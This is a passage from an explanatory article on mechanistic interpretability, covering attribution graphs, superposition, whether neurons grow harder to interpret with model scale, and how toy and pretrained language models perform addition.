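3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. With attention and normalisation fixed, these contributions simply add up. The result is a graph, with features as nodes and contributions as edges.
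4. They remove the less important nodes and edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They group similar features by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, although a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin" also contributes.

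### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's case studies, which include rhyming poems, addition and questions in several languages, come from those successes, and even these capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model."

The error terms stand for computation that no feature explains. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model without including error terms, the most probable next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. This was a fairly demanding test because they had excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with high confidence.

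The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to the first word. They would therefore omit the central step in Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit, in which the "correct letter" heads select which letter to attend to.

A missing feature is also ambiguous. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible rhyme word are sometimes active before the second line begins, which suggests the model plans ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

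Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people have to choose which parts to include in the paper's simple diagrams. The replacement model can also reach the same output as the original model through different computations, which is why the tests on the original model are necessary.

Anthropic has released an open-source library that lets other researchers use the method on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. This work shows that the tools run outside Anthropic, but it doesn't establish whether the explanations they produce are complete.

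It is hard to say how much of the shortfall in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from its size, because Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count and neither paper gives a comparable success rate for a smaller model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checks the method on a known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this circuit in 2023 and found neurons that, for any starting year, promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

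The interpretability company Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features, which matched GPT-2 small's next token 59% of the time. Some features promoted later years on the 1711 prompt, but they did not behave like the known neurons. One promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Both help explain the answer to this prompt, but neither computes "greater than" in general. The method therefore gives a partial and somewhat different account even of a well-understood circuit in a model with 124 million parameters.

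## Do single neurons become harder to interpret as models grow?

The typical neuron in a language model seems to become harder to describe as models grow. But larger models also contain a greater number of neurons that are easy to describe, and some features get their own neuron only above a certain model size. A model would be fairly easy to analyze if each neuron were monosemantic, meaning it responded to only one feature. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, which is why the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku use learned features.

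### How five features fit into two dimensions

The clearest account of how superposition works comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its tiny networks have to compress a list of $n$ features, $x$, into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h$, and then recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature. The bias $b$ shifts each output by a fixed amount, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature in the training data is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

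$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

When a network has only two dimensions to represent five features, it stores more of them as they become sparser. If the features are nearly always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

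The pentagon works because the network can filter out most of the interference. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced and have length 1, and only feature 1 is active, at full strength. Its two neighbours are 72° away, so each picks up a false signal of cos 72°, or 0.31. The other two are 144° away and pick up −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' false signals. It also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69, but the network can make up for that by using directions about 20% longer and a slightly larger bias. It still underestimates features that are only weakly active.

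This fails when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, their sum points towards feature 2, which lies between them. With directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for features 1 and 3. At 90% sparsity, about four in five inputs with any active feature have only one, so such mistakes are rare enough that training still favours this arrangement.

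### What toy models imply about size

The two dimensions in this example are not quite neurons, because the network has no tendency to align features with particular axes. In a transformer's MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. Toy networks with this kind of nonlinearity can form both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Features that are more important and less sparse are more likely to get their own dimension.

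Whether neurons become easier to interpret as models grow depends on how many useful features there are. If there are far more features than dimensions, and all are equally important, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network stores, so the number of features per dimension stays the same. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied networks that could have more neurons than features. Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, and that number kept rising even after the extra neurons had almost stopped improving performance.

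Language contains a long tail of rare names, phrases and facts, so a real model seems unlikely to run out of features to learn. That favours the first case, in which size alone does not reduce the crowding.

Even in toy models, training choices as well as size can affect how easy neurons are to interpret. *Engineering Monosemanticity* obtained more monosemantic neurons by starting training from a negative bias, with little or no drop in performance, even when there were fewer neurons than features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models on 1,000 features and found that weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, changes the amount of superposition. One language model might therefore have neurons that are easier to interpret than those of another model the same size.

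### Superposition in real language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models also use superposition. The researchers looked for Pythia neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons distinguished the compound words from these other combinations almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

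A single neuron of this kind is an unreliable signal, but several combined are reliable. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but otherwise respond mostly to different things. The sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of words in their data. Word pairs are well suited to being represented this way because only one pair can end at any given token, so two of these features are never active at once.

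They also worked out what superposition should look like in the weights. Neurons that detect many word pairs this way should have large input weights and large negative biases, because the bias has to filter out weak false signals, as it does in the pentagon. In all seven models they studied, neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers fit this description much better than neurons in later layers.

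The prediction that real models store overlapping features has therefore held up. The evidence that each feature has one direction is more mixed. Swapping the directions for binding labels or US states changed large models' answers, so the assumption is at least a useful approximation in those cases. However, the digit features that successor heads use covered only some kinds of sequence.

There is less reason to expect the tidy shapes. *Toy Models* describes them as seeming "too elegant to be true" and suggests that they are partly specific to its setup. The neatest ones appear when all features are independent, equally important and equally rare, which is not true of language. Gurnee and colleagues showed that features overlap, but they didn't test whether the features' directions form pentagons or other regular shapes.

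### Using GPT-4 to describe neurons

To compare neurons across models, researchers need some measure of how interpretable a neuron is. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated one. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, and treated each neuron as follows:

1. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and selected the 20 that activated the neuron most.
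2. They showed these to GPT-4, which wrote a short explanation, such as "this neuron activates for military-related words".
3. They gave only the explanation to a second model, also GPT-4, which predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of some text.
4. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s \, \sigma_a}$$

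A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which tracked the stricter score reasonably well.

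Most explanations scored badly. OpenAI's short summary of the project, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports a score of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. At that score, the predictions account for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

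Scores also fell from early to late layers and from smaller to larger models. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. Taken at face value, these results mean neurons become less interpretable with scale.

### Unclear neurons or a weak explainer?

The score depends on GPT-4 as well as on the neuron. A neuron might score low because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, or because the pattern takes more than one short sentence to describe. There is good evidence that the explainer limited the scores. OpenAI reports that more capable explainers got higher average scores, and that even GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores also improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them.

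Later work supports the same conclusion. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to split a neuron's activity into separate meanings and refine the description of each. The resulting explanations predict activations considerably better than explanations written in one pass. But the improvement comes partly from allowing an explanation to list several meanings, and a neuron that needs such a list is still polysemantic, even if the list is accurate.

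Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can also mislead. When Gurnee and colleagues looked up the "prime factors" neuron in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explanation based only on these examples would have described a narrow German-word detector and missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to. This neuron is in the smallest Pythia model, so the method can fail badly even in small models.

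On the other hand, one experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests that GPT-4 was not the main problem. They searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The explainer, the layer and the type of test were the same, so GPT-4 could describe some of what was in the layer when it wasn't limited to single neurons. The comparison favors the directions, because the search selected them for high scores. Still, such a large gap is hard to explain if the neurons were easy to interpret and GPT-4 had failed to explain them.

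The search for directions covered a single layer of one model, so it can't show why scores fell with size. OpenAI suggests that the method may work poorly on larger models because later layers are harder to explain. Those layers handle more abstract properties of the text, which are difficult to describe in a short phrase whether or not the neurons are polysemantic. A useful test would be to repeat the search in models of several sizes. If the best directions kept their high scores while the neurons' scores fell, the cause would be the neurons themselves. If both fell together, a weak explainer would be the more likely cause.

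Explanations with high scores can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the explanations for GPT-2 XL and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons also showed that they had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts they supposedly represented. The best scores therefore overstated how well GPT-2 XL's neurons had been explained, so part of the apparent decline with scale comes from an inflated small-model baseline.

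### Looking for the best neuron instead of the typical one

Bills and colleagues started with a neuron and asked what it represents, whereas Gurnee and colleagues started with a feature and asked which neurons represent it. They collected text with and without each of more than 100 features, including French text, Python code, verbs and people's occupations. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each feature from the activations of neurons in one layer. The probe could use at most $k$ neurons, and they reduced $k$ in stages from 256 to 1.

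If a probe with $k=1$ works well, a single neuron closely tracks the feature, but if the probe needs many neurons, the model may have spread the feature across them. Gurnee and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 only if the probe catches every case with no false positives. They used the best layer for each feature and repeated the experiment in seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

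On average, the larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, the opposite of what the falling explanation scores suggest. But the effect of model size varied widely between kinds of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons as models grew. Size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words, and for some of the simplest text features, such as capitalisation or spacing, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

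Gurnee and colleagues explain this mixture by two processes. First, models learn features in order of usefulness, so every model learns the parts of speech, but only larger ones have room for a neuron for a rarer property. The second process is splitting, in which a larger model replaces one general neuron with several specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for capitals used in abbreviations, constants in computer code and emphasis in online posts.

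Splitting makes the neurons easier to interpret, but makes them look harder to interpret in a probing experiment. No single neuron in the larger model detects all capitalised words, so the probe with $k=1$ gets worse. A researcher who searched a large model for a fixed list of features from a small one would therefore report that the neurons had become less interpretable.

The probes could also overstate the improvement because a larger model has more neurons from which to pick the best one. Pythia-6.9B has about 524,000 neurons, over 40 times as many as Pythia-70M, which has about 12,000. Even a good match doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95, but in ordinary text, titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings.

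Interpretable neurons can also matter less in larger models. Both the smallest model, Pythia-70M, and the largest, Pythia-6.9B, have a neuron that responds almost only to French. Ablating this neuron by setting it to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M but by only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, so its French neuron may simply be one of many that contribute to processing French. Explaining that neuron accounts for much less of the model's behaviour than it does in Pythia-70M.

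*Learning from Emergence* (2023) repeats the comparison with a "French" neuron and draws a stronger conclusion, proposing that having fewer monosemantic neurons is a key reason larger models perform better. The smaller effect of ablation in larger models only weakly supports this. If ten monosemantic neurons each do a tenth of a job, removing one does little harm even though all ten are easy to interpret.

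*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) has more direct evidence. It scored 1,000 randomly chosen neurons at each model size by how strongly they favour one feature in a given set, and the scores dropped as models grew. The features were languages, programming languages and sources of text from Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, so the test, like a probe with a fixed list, can miss neurons that respond to a single feature outside the set. A neuron that responds only to capitalised constants in code would score badly. Researchers also disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or hurt performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites one study that found a benefit from reducing monosemanticity and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

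### More clear neurons, but a smaller share

The results from random neurons and from the best neurons are compatible if the population divides as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, report evidence of such a division in models of up to 30 billion parameters. They look for neurons that behave alike in two separately trained models, assuming that such neurons reflect something in the data rather than an accident of training. This method doesn't require a list of features or a written explanation.

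The researchers ran pairs of similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families on the same text, about 10 million tokens. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. If each was the other's best match, they counted the two as shared, or "Rosetta", neurons. Models with random weights produced very few such pairs, and that number did not increase steadily with model size.

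In trained models, the number of shared neurons $R$ followed a power law in the total number of neurons $N$:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. The models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the largest model has roughly ten times as many shared neurons as the smallest, so the fraction falls to about a fifth of its value in the smallest model.

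Shared neurons also became more selective as Pythia models grew, while the selectivity of the other neurons stayed close to zero. A selective neuron affects a few tokens strongly and has little effect on the rest. Dravid and colleagues measured this by comparing the vector each neuron writes to the residual stream with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary. The shared neurons also became more specialised, with more of their strongest responses in code and mathematics.

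Dravid and colleagues used a single shared neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. A neuron without a counterpart in the other model also responded to JavaScript, but it scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for choosing at random. It also responded to web programming more broadly and to similar languages.

Their explanation for the pattern extends the toy model's trade-off between features that compete for space. Suppose features have a rank $r$, with importance falling as $r^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ measure how far feature $r$ dominates the neuron that represents it best. The network divides a limited budget, proportional to its $N$ neurons, so as to maximise

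$$\sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a blurred feature clearer is worth more than making a clear one clearer still. The best allocation gives features up to some rank $r_0$ a score of $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ and leaves all later ones mixed together. The cutoff $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than $N$.

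If $\beta = 2$, for instance, a network with four times as many neurons isolates twice as many features. The score of a feature that had 3 rises to 15. The clear neurons therefore become clearer, but the number of mixed neurons grows faster than the number of clear ones. The exponents that Dravid and colleagues measured correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

This theory assumes that a network always has more features to represent than neurons, however large it gets. It also treats clear neurons and shared neurons as nearly the same thing, but a model might have a perfectly clear neuron that another model lacks, and the method would count it as unshared. The measure of selectivity would probably also underrate a neuron for French text, which affects a great many tokens slightly. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures as proxies useful for comparing groups of neurons. With that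 caveat, their result explains why the typical neuron can look worse in a larger model while the best ones look better.

### Image models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human judgement to compare the interpretability of nine image models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. They thought larger models might be easier to interpret because such models have more units to devote to separate features. A unit here is a neuron or, in many of these networks, a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image.

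Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. They then had to pick which of two new images activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, most of which the researchers had chosen at random.

When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. Neither more parameters nor more training images made a practical difference, although some models had trained on 400 million images and others on about a million. People did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest model in the test. For every model, they were less accurate when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit.

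An accuracy of 80% overstates how well people understood the units. The new images were those that activated the unit most and least, and performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones. Participants can also answer correctly on the most extreme images when the unit is polysemantic. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, a participant who sees some of each among the examples can still pick the car over an unrelated image.

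The largest model in this test is only 13 times the size of the smallest, compared with nearly 100 times for Gurnee and colleagues' Pythia models. The models in this test also differ in architecture and training, which could hide a small effect of size. The vision part of Dravid and colleagues' study includes models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the average again hides a difference between two groups of neurons. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron had one visual feature in common. In larger models, it found a common feature more often for shared neurons and less often for the others. The flat average over randomly chosen units in the earlier study could also come from two groups changing in opposite directions.

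*Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, an online post, relays a remark by Neel Nanda that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, whereas tiny transformers are fairly easy. He was objecting to a well-known sketch by Chris Olah, in which interpretability falls and then recovers as models become more capable. If Nanda is right, starting from the smallest models is a better strategy for language than for images, and interpretability may change with size differently in the two kinds of model.

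### Ways around polysemantic neurons

One response is to train models whose neurons are clearer in the first place. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, as a replacement for the usual nonlinear function in the MLP. For a layer with inputs $x$, it computes

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax gives the neurons in a layer weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The most active neurons keep most of their activity, while the activity of the others shrinks towards zero. Spreading a feature thinly over many neurons therefore works poorly, which favors features that line up with single neurons.

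Changing the activation function can make neurons easier to interpret. OpenAI reports that training models with different activation functions raised the scores of GPT-4's explanations, which is further evidence that low scores are not due only to the explainer. But the gain may not extend to the whole network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that summarises each neuron in a SoLU model as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. The graphs predict the activations of neurons in early layers well but become less accurate in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues doubt the whole approach because they think models need superposition to perform well, so an architecture that appears to remove it has probably either hidden it or made the model less competitive.

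The other response is to leave the model as it is and stop treating the neuron as the basic unit. The layer 10 experiment showed that some directions are easier to explain than neurons. Sparse autoencoders find thousands or millions of such directions without needing GPT-4 to score each one. Anthropic researchers applied them to a one-layer transformer in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024, so the method carries over from a toy model to a large one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a network contains. Such measurements could show whether superposition increases with model size, without anyone having to describe a neuron in words.

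Like the transcoders behind attribution graphs, a sparse autoencoder never reproduces the original activations exactly, and the model may be using the information that its features leave out. A researcher who inspects only those features could conclude that nearly everything in a large model is interpretable, because the autoencoder has discarded much of what isn't. Neurons are harder to interpret than features, but together they account for everything an MLP does. To compare small and large models fairly, researchers would have to report both how clear the features are and how much of the model's computation they cover.

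## Do pretrained language models add numbers the way toy models do?

Arithmetic allows a more exact test of transfer than most behaviours because researchers know one toy model's algorithm for it almost completely. A small network trained on modular addition turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Pretrained language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters also represent numbers partly as positions on circles, so that part of the finding holds. But Llama-3.1-8B, the only such model researchers have tested closely, does not use the toy network's method for sums that wrap around. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

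### How a one-layer network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on a single task, adding two numbers between 0 and 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The main network had one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 35,000 times as many parameters.

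The network treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation then has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns $a$ into the cosine and sine of the angle $\alpha = w_k a$, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It does the same for $b$, with the angle $\beta = w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the coordinates of the summed angle:

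$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

The cosine of $w_k(a+b-c)$ reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens only if $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. The third step doesn't require multiplying inputs again, because $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are fixed weights. The second step is the difficult one for a neural network, because it has to multiply a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$.

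With a single value of $k$, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. When $k = 14$, raising $c$ by 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a circle. An answer that is 8 too high is therefore 112/113 of a turn away, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998 while the right answer scores 1. To separate them, the network adds the scores from five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k = 35$, the answer that is 8 too high scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

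Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with only one of the frequencies explains more than 85% of the neuron's activity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a lot, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. None of the circuits described in pretrained language models passes a test this strict.

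### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. This late, sudden shift from memorising to generalising is called grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

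Since Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network uses, they could look for traces of the algorithm earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training examples without them. The results divide training into three phases:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorises the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies.
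2. From 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually comes to depend on the five frequencies, even for the pairs it had memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changes.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers disappear from the weights, and accuracy on unseen pairs shoots up.

So the general algorithm was mostly in place before the sudden improvement, but the memorised solution interfered with it on new inputs until the third phase. Weight decay probably drives the shift from memorisation to the general algorithm, which needs smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, the network improved on seen and unseen pairs together, without the delay.

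*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes modular addition as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit matters for the loss. This is plausible for a network trained on one task with a few thousand examples, but it does not show whether pretrained language models grok anything.

### A second algorithm in networks of the same size

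Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the Clock, and found that networks of almost the same design can learn a different one. They trained two one-layer networks to add modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, learned the Clock. The second, whose attention they fixed so that it did not depend on the input, also placed the numbers on circles but combined them with a method they call the Pizza.

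The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. So does the midpoint of 1 and 5, though it is nearer the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The resulting score for an answer $c$ is

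$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. If the two numbers are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are, their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. The network gets around this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. Accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

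This weakness also helps identify the algorithm, because the Clock's scores don't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

Multiplication seems to explain the difference. Attention multiplies weights computed from some tokens by the contents of others, so a normal transformer can form products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons produce easily. As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the algorithm switched sharply between the Clock and the Pizza, and some networks used neither. The number of frequencies also varies with architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*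 (2025) reports from earlier work that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to eight.

If a language model does not use the Clock algorithm, its size may not be the reason. Changing the attention mechanism was enough to make a tiny network learn a different algorithm on the same training task.

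### Heuristic neurons in models of 6 to 70 billion parameters

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how pretrained models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on all four basic operations, using numbers small enough to be single tokens. The detailed figures below are for Llama-3-8B, and the paper reports similar results for the other models.

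Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching and found that only a few attention heads matter. Each copies information about one of the numbers, or about the operator, to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. A simple classifier could extract the answer from the last token's activations only from layer 16 onwards. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. The researchers then found that 200 neurons per layer in the later MLPs, or about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness.

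Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of each of these neurons against the two numbers in the prompt, and most of the plots showed a recognisable pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when both numbers are odd. They call such rules heuristics.

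For 226 − 68, the layer 24 neuron raises the score of 158, but also those of 157 and 171. If other neurons promote answers ending in 8, and still others promote answers between 140 and 165, then 168 and 148 each get two of the three boosts and only 158 gets all three. The rules together identify the answer, although none does so alone. Nikankin and colleagues used an automated test to sort the top neurons into types of heuristic. To match a rule, a neuron needed at least a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate it and those to which the rule applies. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons fitted at least one type.

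Ablation experiments tested this account. Removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts where that heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. Across model sizes, removing neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from other heuristics. Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's score, which may help explain the errors.

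Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table of sums. The main weakness in this argument, which they acknowledge, is that people chose the types of heuristic by looking at plots. A pattern that looks like a separate rule could still be one part of an organised calculation.

The development of these neurons looks different from grokking. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B checkpoints from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000, and found that the final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain at the end already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there is no sign that the model relied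 on a different method earlier in this period. However, the analysis can't show what happened before step 23,000, when the model was still learning to add.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about similar models. They studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99: GPT-J (80.5% of sums correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B (98.0%).

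They started with how the models represent a single number $a$. Its activations are approximately a weighted combination of these terms:

$$a,\quad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each period $T$ gives a circle. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 is at the same place as 27 and 47, because all three end in 7. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 100 gives a rough position between 0 and 99. The plain term $a$ gives a position along a straight line. A path that goes round a circle while advancing along a line is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

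To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers replaced GPT-J's real activations for $a$ with their nine-term helix approximation. At the best layer, this had 86% as much effect on the right answer's score as patching in the real activations. The nine directions that capture the most variation in the activations achieved 73%, and a nine-term polynomial achieved 37%. When they fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no relevant effect, so the helix doesn't work merely because its formula is flexible enough to fit anything.

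GPT-J computes the sum in the middle of its 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and those from layer 19 on turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this is the Clock algorithm.

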